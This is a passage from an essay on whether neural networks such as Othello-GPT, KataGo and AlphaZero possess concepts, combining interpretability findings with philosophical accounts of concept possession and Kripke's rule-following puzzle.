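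So the model has a good representation of the board but seems to build it with a patchwork of rules. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, this would be state-of-the-world understanding without principled understanding. The model may not always use the representation, either. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found hints that the model uses other circuits near the end of the game, perhaps because shortcuts are good enough when few squares remain.

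### Good routes from an incoherent map

A model can track its location and still represent the connections between places poorly. Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained language models on turn-by-turn directions between pairs of intersections in Manhattan. One model was trained only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some noise, and a third on random walks.

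All three models nearly always predicted legal turns. A probe could identify the current intersection about 91% of the time in the model trained on shortest routes. By the standards of the Othello experiments, these results suggest that the model had learned a map.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the map was coherent. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns should be possible after both. The model trained on shortest routes treated such pairs alike only about 10% of the time. When two routes ended at different intersections, it identified only about a fifth of the continuations that were possible after one but not the other. A map reconstructed from its directions included streets that do not exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles.

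The bad map hardly mattered until the researchers forced the model off its route. When they overrode its choice at about one turn in a hundred, the share of valid routes fell from almost all to roughly two-thirds. The model trained on random walks coped much better with detours and had a more coherent map, though it too treated only about half of the matching pairs alike. Random walks include odd turns that shortest routes don't, so this is some evidence that variety in training helps, although the random-walk model also had far more training data. In the same tests on Othello, a model trained on random games was likewise far more coherent than one trained on championship games.

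In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving round stars, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. According to Newton, those orbits result from a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

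where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further to output the force at each moment. A model that had already organised its predictions around Newton's law should have found this easy, but its forces were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted those forces, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems, and none made physical sense.

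The model may still have known something general about orbits. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, and a model could predict new orbits from regularities like Kepler's. But someone who knew only Kepler's regularities couldn't use them to work out the path of a cannonball, whereas Newton's law covers both. Mitchell and Krakauer use the same history, from Ptolemy through Kepler to Newton, to illustrate how human understanding moves towards more compact models based on causes.

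### A mix of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz think that large language models contain almost the whole range of mechanisms at once. Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet (a direction in the model's internal numbers) that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers at Anthropic fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form. Their example of state-of-the-world understanding is Othello-GPT, and their example of principled understanding is the circular method for addition.

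But the same models also store passages of text word for word and rely on crude shortcuts. These mechanisms run in parallel and combine to produce the output. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway raises the scores of sports in general, while another links Jordan to basketball. Beckmann and Queloz call these mechanisms a "motley mix" and compare them to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another.

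In this example the pathways agree, but they can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that checks whether an argument is logically valid. The argument "all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" is valid, but models are less likely to accept it than a valid argument about apples and edible fruits. This happens because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements are and outweigh the logical circuit.

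A 2025 analysis by Jack Merullo and colleagues suggests that some of these mechanisms can be separated. They looked for weights that matter across many inputs and weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind largely stopped a model from reciting memorised text and answering factual questions from memory, but mostly spared its logical reasoning.

One objection to Beckmann and Queloz is that their clearest cases come from tiny networks with a single task. They accept that Othello is a closed world and that success there may not carry over to the real one. But researchers have found general mechanisms in large models too. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, detects when a line is about to end by using a kind of rotation to compare the number of characters it has written with the length of the line. It is much less clear how much of a large model's behaviour depends on mechanisms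 like this.

Another objection is that the general methods were fixed during training, whereas a person who understands can find a new principle on the spot. Beckmann and Queloz call the first kind of understanding crystallised and the second fluid. They cite weak results on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each have a new rule, as evidence that language models have little fluid understanding. Newer models score far higher on the first version of ARC than earlier language models did, which weakens that evidence.

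Beckmann and Queloz also consider the reply that people rely on heuristics too. They answer that people can override their heuristics and look for simpler explanations that cover more cases, and that this is part of what makes human understanding trustworthy. That is true of people at their best, but in a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people accepted about 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and only 56% of those with unbelievable ones. Most of them presumably could have seen that the arguments with unbelievable conclusions were valid too. The difference between people and language models here seems to be one of degree, and it is large only if people correct themselves much more often than models do.

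### When a heuristic takes over

If general methods and heuristics add their effects together, a model can be almost perfect on one case and almost certainly wrong on a similar one. Suppose that it has to choose between two answers. A general mechanism adds g to the score of the right answer, and misleading heuristics add h to the score of the wrong one. Under the usual rule for turning scores into probabilities, the chance of the right answer is

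1 / (1 + e^−(g − h)).

With g = 4 and no misleading heuristics, the model is right 98% of the time. If an irrelevant detail triggers heuristics with h = 8, the model is right only 2% of the time and gives the wrong answer with 98% confidence, although the general mechanism is working as before. Real models are more complicated, but this shows how a small change to a case can cause a sudden and confident failure.

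Failures should then cluster around whatever triggers the heuristics, which may have nothing to do with what people find difficult. The apple arguments fit this, since the implausible words change the answer but not the logic. The shortest-route model fails in a related way, because it has no general mechanism to use when the usual regularities no longer hold. The model trained on the 15-puzzle, which could finish a long solution but not start from a nearly finished board, may be another case, although nobody has examined its mechanism. The failed sums in Nikankin and colleagues' experiment fit less well, because the right answer scored only slightly below the wrong one and no particular feature seemed to be responsible.

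People can also make the idea that a model mixes a general method with heuristics fit any result if they apply it only afterwards, because they can credit successes to the method and blame failures on the heuristics. Researchers can test the idea by identifying the mechanisms first and then predicting which cases the model will get wrong.

It also makes the difference between a slip and a deficit more definite. In a slip, the network has a general mechanism but something interferes with it, so suppressing the interference should bring back the right answer without further training. Suppression will not help with a deficit, because the mechanism is absent. Nanda and colleagues' network passed a test of this kind midway through training, when the output from its five frequencies alone was already improving but its answers to unseen sums were still poor. Altering KataGo's ring channels, as Wang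 and colleagues suggested, would be a similar test.

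## What it takes to possess a concept

People who have a concept still make mistakes with it, so KataGo could have the concept of a liberty and still lose rings of stones. Whether a mistake shows that a concept is missing depends on what it takes to have the concept, and philosophers have given several incompatible accounts of this.

### Sorting is not enough

A thermostat turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold, and a parrot can learn to say "That's red" when it sees something red. Robert Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, argues that neither has the concept it seems to apply. Responding reliably to a property is not enough for having a concept, since even a piece of iron does that when it rusts in some surroundings and not in others.

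Brandom takes from Wilfrid Sellars the idea that the thermostat and the parrot lack a grasp of inferences. Someone who has the concept of red can tell in practice what follows from a thing's being red and what implies that it is red. The parrot does not treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", or as ruling out "That's green". On this view, nobody can have just one concept, because grasping one means connecting it with others.

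These inferences need not involve any logic. Anyone who infers from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" that "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" shows a grasp of west and east. Understanding "liberty" in Go involves similar inferences. If a group has one liberty left and it is the opponent's turn, the opponent can normally capture the group. If an empty point touches a group in two places, it still counts as only one liberty.

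A camera that beeped whenever a group was down to its last liberty would be like a thermostat, and so would the hand-written code that gives KataGo's network its liberty counts, taken by itself. The network does more with the counts, using them to help choose which groups to attack and predict who will win. But Brandom would not call this inference in the full sense. For him, a response has conceptual content only if it plays a part in making claims and in giving and asking for reasons, and a Go program makes no claims. This standard is demanding, because babies seem to fail it too. A language model comes closer to meeting it, though a model may define a word correctly and then misapply it.

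### Inferences a thinker must find compelling

Christopher Peacocke gave a more exact account in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He holds that each concept has its own possession condition, which states what a thinker must be like to have it. To have the concept of conjunction, which English expresses with "and", a thinker must find three kinds of step compelling:

- from p and q, taken separately, to "p and q"
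- from "p and q" to p
- from "p and q" to q

The thinker must find the steps *primitively* compelling, meaning that she does not accept them on the basis of a further argument, and she must find them compelling because they have these forms. Someone who accepted a step only because she had memorised the sentences would not qualify. Peacocke adds that a possession condition must not presuppose what it is meant to explain. It would be circular, for example, to say that a person has the concept of red if she thinks of red things as red.

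Peacocke did not discuss Go, but a condition for "liberty" in his style might require a player to find these steps compelling:

- from "this point is empty and next to a stone of group g" to "this point is a liberty of g", and back
- from "g has no liberties" to "g comes off the board"

A beginner who counts slowly meets this condition. So does a player who loses count halfway round a ring of thirty stones, because the condition covers only single points, not long counts. A table of stored positions does not meet it, because nothing in the table depends on the form of a step.

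It is hard to say whether KataGo passes. If Wu is right about double-counting, the network keeps only a running total, which doesn't involve judging that a particular point is a liberty of a particular group. The network would have a useful estimate of how safe each group is without having the concept of a liberty. But it might represent individual liberties elsewhere, and we can't tell from its lost games whether it does.

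### Recombining the parts of a thought

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a requirement, the generality constraint, that does not single out any particular inference. A person who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G. For example, someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is bald can think that John is bald. Evans reasoned that a thought draws on separate abilities, such as the ability to think of John and the ability to think of being happy, each of which the thinker can use in other thoughts. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, similarly describes concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts.

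Suppose a player can think that the white group in the corner has three liberties, and that the black group is a ring. By the generality constraint, she can also think that the black ring has three liberties. That thought may be false, because the constraint concerns which thoughts she can have, not whether they are true. KataGo's blunders therefore don't show that it violates the constraint. A network that mistook a ring with 6 liberties for one with 18 would still be applying to the ring whatever it applies to other groups.

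Some of the local rules inside Othello-GPT seem to violate the requirement that a concept apply beyond particular cases, because a rule that marks three particular squares as the opponent's can't be used for similar squares elsewhere. A person who could think of discs as trapped only on those three squares would not have the concept of trapping a disc.

Elisabeth Camp has criticised Evans's Generality Constraint in two papers. Evans exempted combinations that seem to make no sense, such as "Julius Caesar is a prime number". In *The Generality Constraint and Categorial Restrictions* (2004), Camp objected that people do understand such sentences. They can see that if Caesar were a prime number, he would be a number. Without the exemption, the constraint demands more of a thinker. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), she argued that a thinker needs to be able to form many of the possible combinations,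 not all of them, but must be able to do so when the situation being thought about is absent.

KataGo partly meets Camp's added condition. Its network evaluates only the position it receives, but its search generates positions that have not yet arisen, so the program as a whole deals with absent situations. However, it reaches them only by legal moves from the current board, while a human player can also ask how many liberties a group would have if a certain stone had never been there.

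### Fodor's case against inferences and sorting

Jerry Fodor denied that having a concept requires a thinker to draw any particular inferences or sort things correctly. In *Having Concepts* (2004), he claims that having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs as such. The words "as such" are needed because, if dogs were Granny's favourite animals, a person could think about Granny's favourite animals without thinking of them as dogs.

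In one argument, Fodor asks which inferences a person must accept to possess the concept of a tree. If all of them are required, two people who disagree about anything to do with trees have different concepts of a tree, so they are not really disagreeing about trees. If only some are required, some principle must separate the inferences that belong to the concept from mere beliefs about trees, and Fodor thinks nobody has found one. The condition for "liberty" suggested above has the same problem. It stops at capture, so a player who doesn't know that two eyes make a group safe can still meet it, but it is hard to say why it should stop there.

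Another argument is that abilities to recognise things do not combine as concepts do. Nobody can recognise every dog in all conditions, so having the concept of a dog can require at most the ability to recognise good examples in good conditions. Fodor invents a species called the night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, so a person who can recognise both may be unable to recognise a night-flying bluebird. She can still think about one, because she has the concepts that make up the thought.

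Fodor's view fits the ring problem surprisingly well. A player may count the liberties of ordinary groups correctly and recognise a ring, yet still miscount the ring's liberties. If Fodor is right, her mistake is not evidence that she lacks the concept of a liberty or of a ring.

Fodor also argues that the requirements are circular. A person could separate dogs from other animals by listening for barks, without having the concept of a dog. To show that she had the concept, she would have to sort them as dogs, which already requires it. Testing her on imaginary animals would help, but this kind of test doesn't work for every concept. Every possible triangle is a closed three-sided figure and vice versa, yet someone might have one of those concepts without the other. Fodor makes a similar complaint about Peacocke's phrase "because they have these forms". If it means that the form is the thinker's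 reason for accepting the step, she must already be able to recognise a conjunction. It could instead mean that the form merely causes her to accept the step, but Fodor thinks this reading fails too.

These arguments work better against a fixed list of required inferences than against the looser idea that a person with a concept must get *something* right with it. If a player never recognised a liberty and drew no correct conclusion about one, it would be hard to say why any of her thoughts counted as being about liberties. Colin McGinn complains in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that an ability to think about something is still an ability, so Fodor has only produced another version of the view he attacks. McGinn thinks that concepts are more basic than abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the default view in cognitive science is that concepts are representations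 in the mind. If that view is right, the way to find out whether a program has a concept is to look for the representation.

### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it is in his wrists and fingers. One day he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his leg. The argument runs:

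1. Before the visit, the man believed that he had arthritis in his thigh.
2. Nobody can believe that without having the concept of arthritis.
3. The man did not know that arthritis affects only joints, which is part of the definition.
4. Therefore, a person can have a concept while misunderstanding something basic about it.

In response to the doctor, the man concludes that he was wrong about his illness. This counts against rejecting the first premise on the grounds that he had a private concept that also covered thighs and used the wrong word for it. A man with such a concept could have insisted that his belief was true and that he had only expressed it badly.

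Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where doctors use the word "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh too. When this man says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he may be right, and he is not talking about what we call arthritis. He is the same internally in both cases, so what he thinks must depend partly on the people around him. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, describes a similar argument that people have the concept of water partly because they interact with H₂O and defer to experts about it. Some philosophers therefore divide a concept into an internal part that helps to explain what a person does and an external part that determines what the concept applies to.

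A Go beginner who thinks that empty points diagonal to a stone are liberties is like Burge's patient. She means by "liberty" what other players mean, so when she counts the diagonals she is wrong about liberties. A program that learned by self-play has no such word and nobody to defer to. If something inside it gives the number of liberties for ordinary groups but a different number for rings, no community's usage determines whether it is miscounting liberties or correctly counting something else. What could determine this is an old puzzle about following rules.

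The argument about water gives more support to the view that a program has the concept of a liberty. The real rules of capture shape what the network learns in self-play, so a state that developed because it tracked liberties could perhaps represent them even when it goes wrong. But the state's success on groups that were not large rings would also explain why it developed, so its history does not clearly favour one interpretation.

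Language models learn from a community's words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that this may be enough for a model's words to refer to the same things as ours. Chatbots also accept corrections, but they sometimes accept wrong ones from users, so accepting a correction is weaker evidence of deference to experts than it was in the patient's case.

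### Experts who reject basic inferences

The patient defers to his doctor, but in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson discusses people who reject a basic truth or inference after careful thought and do not intend to change their minds. He is arguing against the idea that anyone who understands certain sentences must accept them. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls this idea a strict understanding-assent link. The usual example of such a sentence is "Every vixen is a female fox."

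Williamson invents a man called Peter who rejects even "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks a statement beginning with "every" is true only if at least one thing of the kind it mentions exists, and he believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. Another character, Stephen, thinks that some animals are borderline vixens and that the sentence is therefore neither true nor false. Both have strange opinions, but they learned English in the ordinary way and people can argue with them about foxes.

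A real example concerns modus ponens, the step from "if p, then q" and p to q. In 1980 Ronald Reagan was far ahead of Jimmy Carter, the Democrat, in the polls for the American presidential election. John Anderson, whom the example treats as the only other Republican, was a distant third. Vann McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, considers this argument:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
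2. A Republican will win.
3. Therefore, if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

People following the polls had good reason to believe both premises but no reason to believe the conclusion, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win. McGee concluded that modus ponens is not valid in general. Many logicians disagree with him, but Williamson points out that it would be absurd to tell an expert on conditionals that he doesn't understand the word "if". So understanding "if" does not require accepting modus ponens without exception.

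McGee's doubts apply only where one conditional contains another, so a defender of the strict link could require people to accept only the simpler cases. Williamson replies that somebody could have theoretical reasons, good or bad, for rejecting those too. A defender could also say that Peter still has a tendency to accept the sentence but that his theories suppress this tendency, much as the familiar checkmate kept strong chess players from seeing the shorter one. Williamson thinks the tendency could disappear altogether. In his view, these people remain competent because they use a word in the ordinary way on many points, which makes up for their odd use of it on one.

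KataGo has plenty of this kind of compensation, because it handles nearly every other group well. So the rings it lost don't seem enough on their own to show that it lacks the concept. But McGee is competent even in the disputed cases. He can say what other people would conclude about the election and why he thinks they are mistaken, while KataGo gives no sign of treating rings as an exception. Williamson also starts with people whose understanding nobody doubts and asks whether one strange opinion takes it away. With a program, the dispute is about whether it had the concept in the first place, and compensation alone can't settle that.

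### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so any human concepts inside it must have come from the game itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such concepts with probes, as in the Othello experiments. They treated a concept as a formula that gives every position a number. They took some formulas from Stockfish 8's evaluation, which scores features such as king safety and mobility, and wrote 116 more, including one for whether pieces are pinned.

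For each concept they trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. The probe computed a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, and a penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so that it could do little calculation of its own. For concepts that vary by degree, its score was

r² = 1 − (sum of the squared errors) / (sum of the squared differences from the average).

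A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. McGrath and colleagues repeated this at every layer for copies of the network saved over a million training steps.

Probes found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. After ten layers, a probe predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75 in copies trained for at least 64,000 steps. Many concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, about when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate improved from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's replies even without search. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result from the difference in pieces alone, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn.

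The probe hardly detected some other concepts, especially ones about pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The network may not represent them, or the penalty may have kept the probe from finding information spread over many numbers. A high score is not conclusive either. McGrath and colleagues stress that the probe may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept, and the network may not use what the probe finds.

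Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested more directly whether a network uses a concept. They had 100 chess puzzles for each human strategic theme they studied, such as vacating a square for another piece. For every theme, they found a direction in AlphaZero's internal numbers and shifted the numbers slightly in that direction. This could make the network choose a correct move more often. The gain was largest for the directions that had best separated positions with the theme from positions without it.

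### New concepts for grandmasters

Schut and colleagues also wanted to find concepts that people did not already have. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", by which they mean something useful, free of irrelevant detail and teachable to another agent. To find candidates, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They looked for a direction v such that

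v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step, where z stands for the network's internal numbers and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed, which favoured ideas that it learned late.

A teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The test used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions showing the concept. That version trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. A further filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, keeping only those that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than the patterns in human games.

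The human pupils were four elite grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues did not say which grandmaster got which results.

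| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle. No comparison group studied unrelated positions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players could also have learned that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves, without learning any particular concept.

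The players' comments give some reason to think they learned more than that. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one example, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that will leave the pawn weak later, then retreats the bishop. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but afterwards explained what the detour achieved. That player solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, then two of the four new ones. The players did not grasp another concept, playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could keep an extra pawn.

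Teaching a concept does not prove that the teacher has it. The chess grandmaster John Nunn drew new advice about endgames from look-up tables, and nobody thinks the tables had the concepts he found.

### From an internal state to a concept

AlphaZero has internal states that track chess concepts, and altering some of them changes its moves. That is not enough to possess a concept, because a simple thermostat also has an internal state that tracks temperature and controls what it does. Its metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heat.

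Unlike AlphaZero's internal states, the strip has only one effect, whatever else is going on in the house. In AlphaZero, a threat to the king can matter more or less depending on material, mobility and whose turn it is, and the direction for a single theme improves play in many different positions. This is the beginning of the recombination that Evans and Camp require. Peacocke would also want to know whether the network moves from one state to another because of their form, which neither study tested. For Fodor, it would matter whether the state represents, say, mobility itself or something that usually goes with it. Brandom would still object that AlphaZero gives no reasons, but that objection applies to any program that only plays, however well its internal states fit together. Without his requirement, it seems fair to credit AlphaZero with some chess concepts, at least within the game.

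Researchers could investigate "liberty" in the same way, preferably in a program that does not receive liberty counts from hand-written code. They would look for the state that represents how many liberties a group has and change it from four to one. If the program has the concept, this one change should make it try to capture the group when playing against it, try to rescue the group when playing for it, and rate the enemy stones around the group as safer. If the change had all these effects for both ordinary groups and rings, the program would have a concept of liberties that it sometimes applied wrongly, like the beginner who counts diagonals. If each effect needed a separate change for each shape of group, there would be little reason to say that the program had a single concept of a liberty.

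## Having almost the right rule

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who is learning to write out series of numbers. The order "+2" calls for 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The pupil passes the teacher's exercises and tests, which go up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

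The pupil doesn't see what is wrong. He thought this was how he was supposed to do it, and may insist that he went on in the same way as before. Repeating the old examples won't help, since he got all of those right. Wittgenstein suggests that this person naturally understands "+2" as we would understand an order to add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000, then 6 up to 3,000.

Wittgenstein thinks nobody can say how many numbers a pupil must get right before we can say that he has mastered a series. It is also hard to say what state of mind produces the right numbers, if understanding is that state and the numbers are only evidence of it. Someone who watches a friend write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 may think of the formula n² + n − 1, or notice that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or think of nothing in particular and simply be able to continue. Even thinking of the formula would not show that he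 understands the series, because people can apply a formula in more than one way.

The teacher has a similar problem. When he gave the order "+2", he presumably never thought about what comes after 100,034. So what made it true that he meant 100,036?

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a sharper puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

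x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, she should have answered 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through the argument in detail. In outline, it is:

1. All of Jones's past sums fit quus as well as plus.
2. If she meant plus, some fact about her makes this true.
3. That fact must pick out plus rather than quus, and must show why 125 is the answer she *should* give.
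4. No fact about her past behaviour or her mind does this.
5. Therefore, nothing makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus.

The sceptic lets Jones remember everything she has ever done or thought, and concludes that if she still can't find the missing fact, it doesn't exist. The same argument applies to what anyone means now. Kripke found this conclusion intolerable. It conflicts with the ordinary view, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, that the rule for addition already fixes the answer to every sum, however large.

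Jones could reply that she learned a general method. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count", since she has never counted a combined heap when one of the original heaps held 57 or more marbles. Any instruction she gives to explain "count" raises the same question.

### What could make it plus

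Jones might mean plus because she is disposed to give the sum, even for numbers she has never encountered. But some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there. Paul Boghossian objects that it would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but this doesn't make her a potential world champion.

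Mistakes cause a further difficulty. Smith never carries when he adds, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. If what he means depends only on what he is disposed to say, he means a function for which 28 is correct, and he never gets a sum wrong. Some defenders of this view therefore count only what a person would say in normal conditions, when clear-headed and sober. But Smith may fail to carry even then. Kripke also objected that a disposition determines what someone will say, not what they should say.

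Another answer is that plus is simpler than quus. Kripke thought simplicity could help people choose between two hypotheses only if there was a fact for one of them to get right, which the sceptic denies. David Lewis gave simplicity a bigger role, holding that some properties are more natural than others and that their naturalness helps determine what people mean. On this view, plus is more natural because it works the same way for all numbers, while quus works differently for large ones. Critics reply that it is unclear what makes a mathematical function natural, and that Jones knows what she means without comparing the candidates. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), which starts from Kripke's puzzle, tries to make a related idea precise for operations on lists. It uses symmetries to characterise operations that extend consistently from short lists to long ones.

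Ruth Millikan appeals to purpose instead. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), she discusses male hoverflies, which intercept passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across the eye. A fly may never have met some of these angles, but there is still a right way for it to turn, because its ancestors found mates by conforming to one rule, and adding an exception for those angles would not help explain their success. On her account, human meaning has a similar but less direct basis in evolution and learning. But the ancestors also met only finitely many cases. If none of them met those angles, the rule with the exception fits their successes equally well, and Millikan seems to need something like simplicity to exclude it.

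Kripke himself, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact about Jones that settles what she means. People say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre. This practice is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way. But the community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask what it meant. And if no fact settles which rule anyone follows, it is hard to see how one could settle whether people follow the rules of this practice.

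Other philosophers reject the way Kripke sets up the problem. John McDowell argues that the sceptic wrongly assumes people must always interpret a rule before they can follow it. In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg (2020) objects that McDowell treats the pupil as applying a rule he has already grasped, when he is still learning what "+2" means. She thinks going on with a series is more basic than following a rule, and that 1004 is wrong simply because it does not fit what the pupil wrote before.

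### Two ways to count liberties

Hardly anyone would ever mean quus. Wu's suggestion about KataGo is a more realistic example of a deviant rule, which agrees with the intended rule on almost every case anyone meets and departs from it elsewhere. He compared two definitions of a group's liberty count:

- the size of the set of empty points next to the group
- a running sum, which starts at one stone with the number of empty points next to it, adds the same number for each neighbouring stone of the group, then for their neighbours, and so on, without stepping straight back to the stone it has just left

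His version of the running sum also subtracts something when one empty point touches the group on several sides, but this never happens in the following example.

Suppose sixteen black stones lie in a straight line, numbered from left to right. White has filled every point next to them except four, beside stones 3, 7, 11 and 15, so the set of liberties has four members. A running sum spreading outward from stone 7 counts one liberty there, two more when it reaches stones 3 and 11 after four steps, and the last when it reaches stone 15 after eight. It then reaches the end of the line and stays at 4.

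In another position, sixteen black stones form the border of a five-by-five square, with eight white stones inside around one empty point. (This position is only for counting, since in a real game Black could capture the white stones inside at once.) White has also filled every point next to the outside of the ring except four, one beside the middle stone of each side, so the set again has four members. The running sum starts at the middle of the top side, counts one liberty there, and reaches the middle of the left and right sides after four steps. After eight steps it reaches the middle of the bottom side from both directions, adds the same liberty twice, and continues round the ring.

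| Steps | Sum for the line | Sum for the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 16 | 4 | 9 |
| 40 | 4 | 21 |

The sum for the ring jumps from 3 to 5, so it is never right. It would grow forever, but a network has to stop at its last layer.

Wu considers the set more elegant mathematically but the running sum easier to compute, because it doesn't require a record of the stones already passed. Programmers often make the same mistake when they write code to explore connected points and forget to record which ones it has visited. The code then works on anything that branches but fails on loops. Adding such a record to the running sum would make the two definitions agree everywhere.

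This running sum illustrates the kind of rule a network might learn. Nobody has confirmed that KataGo computes anything like it, and KataGo already receives liberty counts from hand-written code.

Quus treats large numbers differently from small ones, but the running sum applies the same step at every stone, whether or not the group forms a ring. Someone who counted liberties this way could claim more plausibly than Wittgenstein's pupil to have gone on in the same way.

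### A wrong count or a different concept?

Suppose a Go network does compute the running sum. Is 21 a wrong count of the ring's liberties, or the right value of some other quantity?

If the network's dispositions decide what it represents, then 21 is the correct value of some other quantity. The problem of numbers too large to add doesn't arise here, because a Go board has finitely many positions and the network gives a definite output for each. But the problem of mistakes gets worse, because on this account the network can never miscount. Restricting the account to normal conditions doesn't help, since nothing like drink or tiredness interferes with the network when it evaluates a ring. A defender could reply that the whole program would save its rings if it could search without limit, but this is like giving Jones a brain the size of the universe, since KataGo still chose losing moves in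 some positions after a billion visits.

Simplicity is not a clear way to choose between the two, because the set is simpler to define and the running sum is simpler to compute. Lewis objected that quus does different things in different cases, but that objection doesn't apply to the running sum. He also wanted the most natural meaning *that fits the facts about use*, and the set doesn't fit what the network does with rings.

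Millikan's approach favours saying that the network miscounts. The running sum helped in training because it usually equalled the number of liberties, and liberties matter whether or not they equal the sum, because a group without any comes off the board. Someone could object that large rings hardly ever occurred in training, so the sum's function is only to count the liberties of other groups. In that case 21 would be neither right nor wrong. Either way, it would be a mistake to say that the network correctly represents the running sum.

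By the standards of Go players, 21 is plainly wrong. It is less clear why those standards should apply to a network that learned by playing against itself. Unlike Burge's patient, it has no community to defer to. Wu later added ring positions to the training games, which brought the network a little closer to having a teacher, but it still learned from the results of games, not from being told it had miscounted.

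In Ginsborg's view, a person who continues a series takes each step to be appropriate to the earlier ones. If a network has no such attitude, her account suggests that it isn't following either rule, even though its output fits one of them.

Millikan's approach seems the most useful here because it provides a standard for a network's mistakes that depends neither on the network's own output nor on what people call a liberty. It probably won't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but the other answers don't either.

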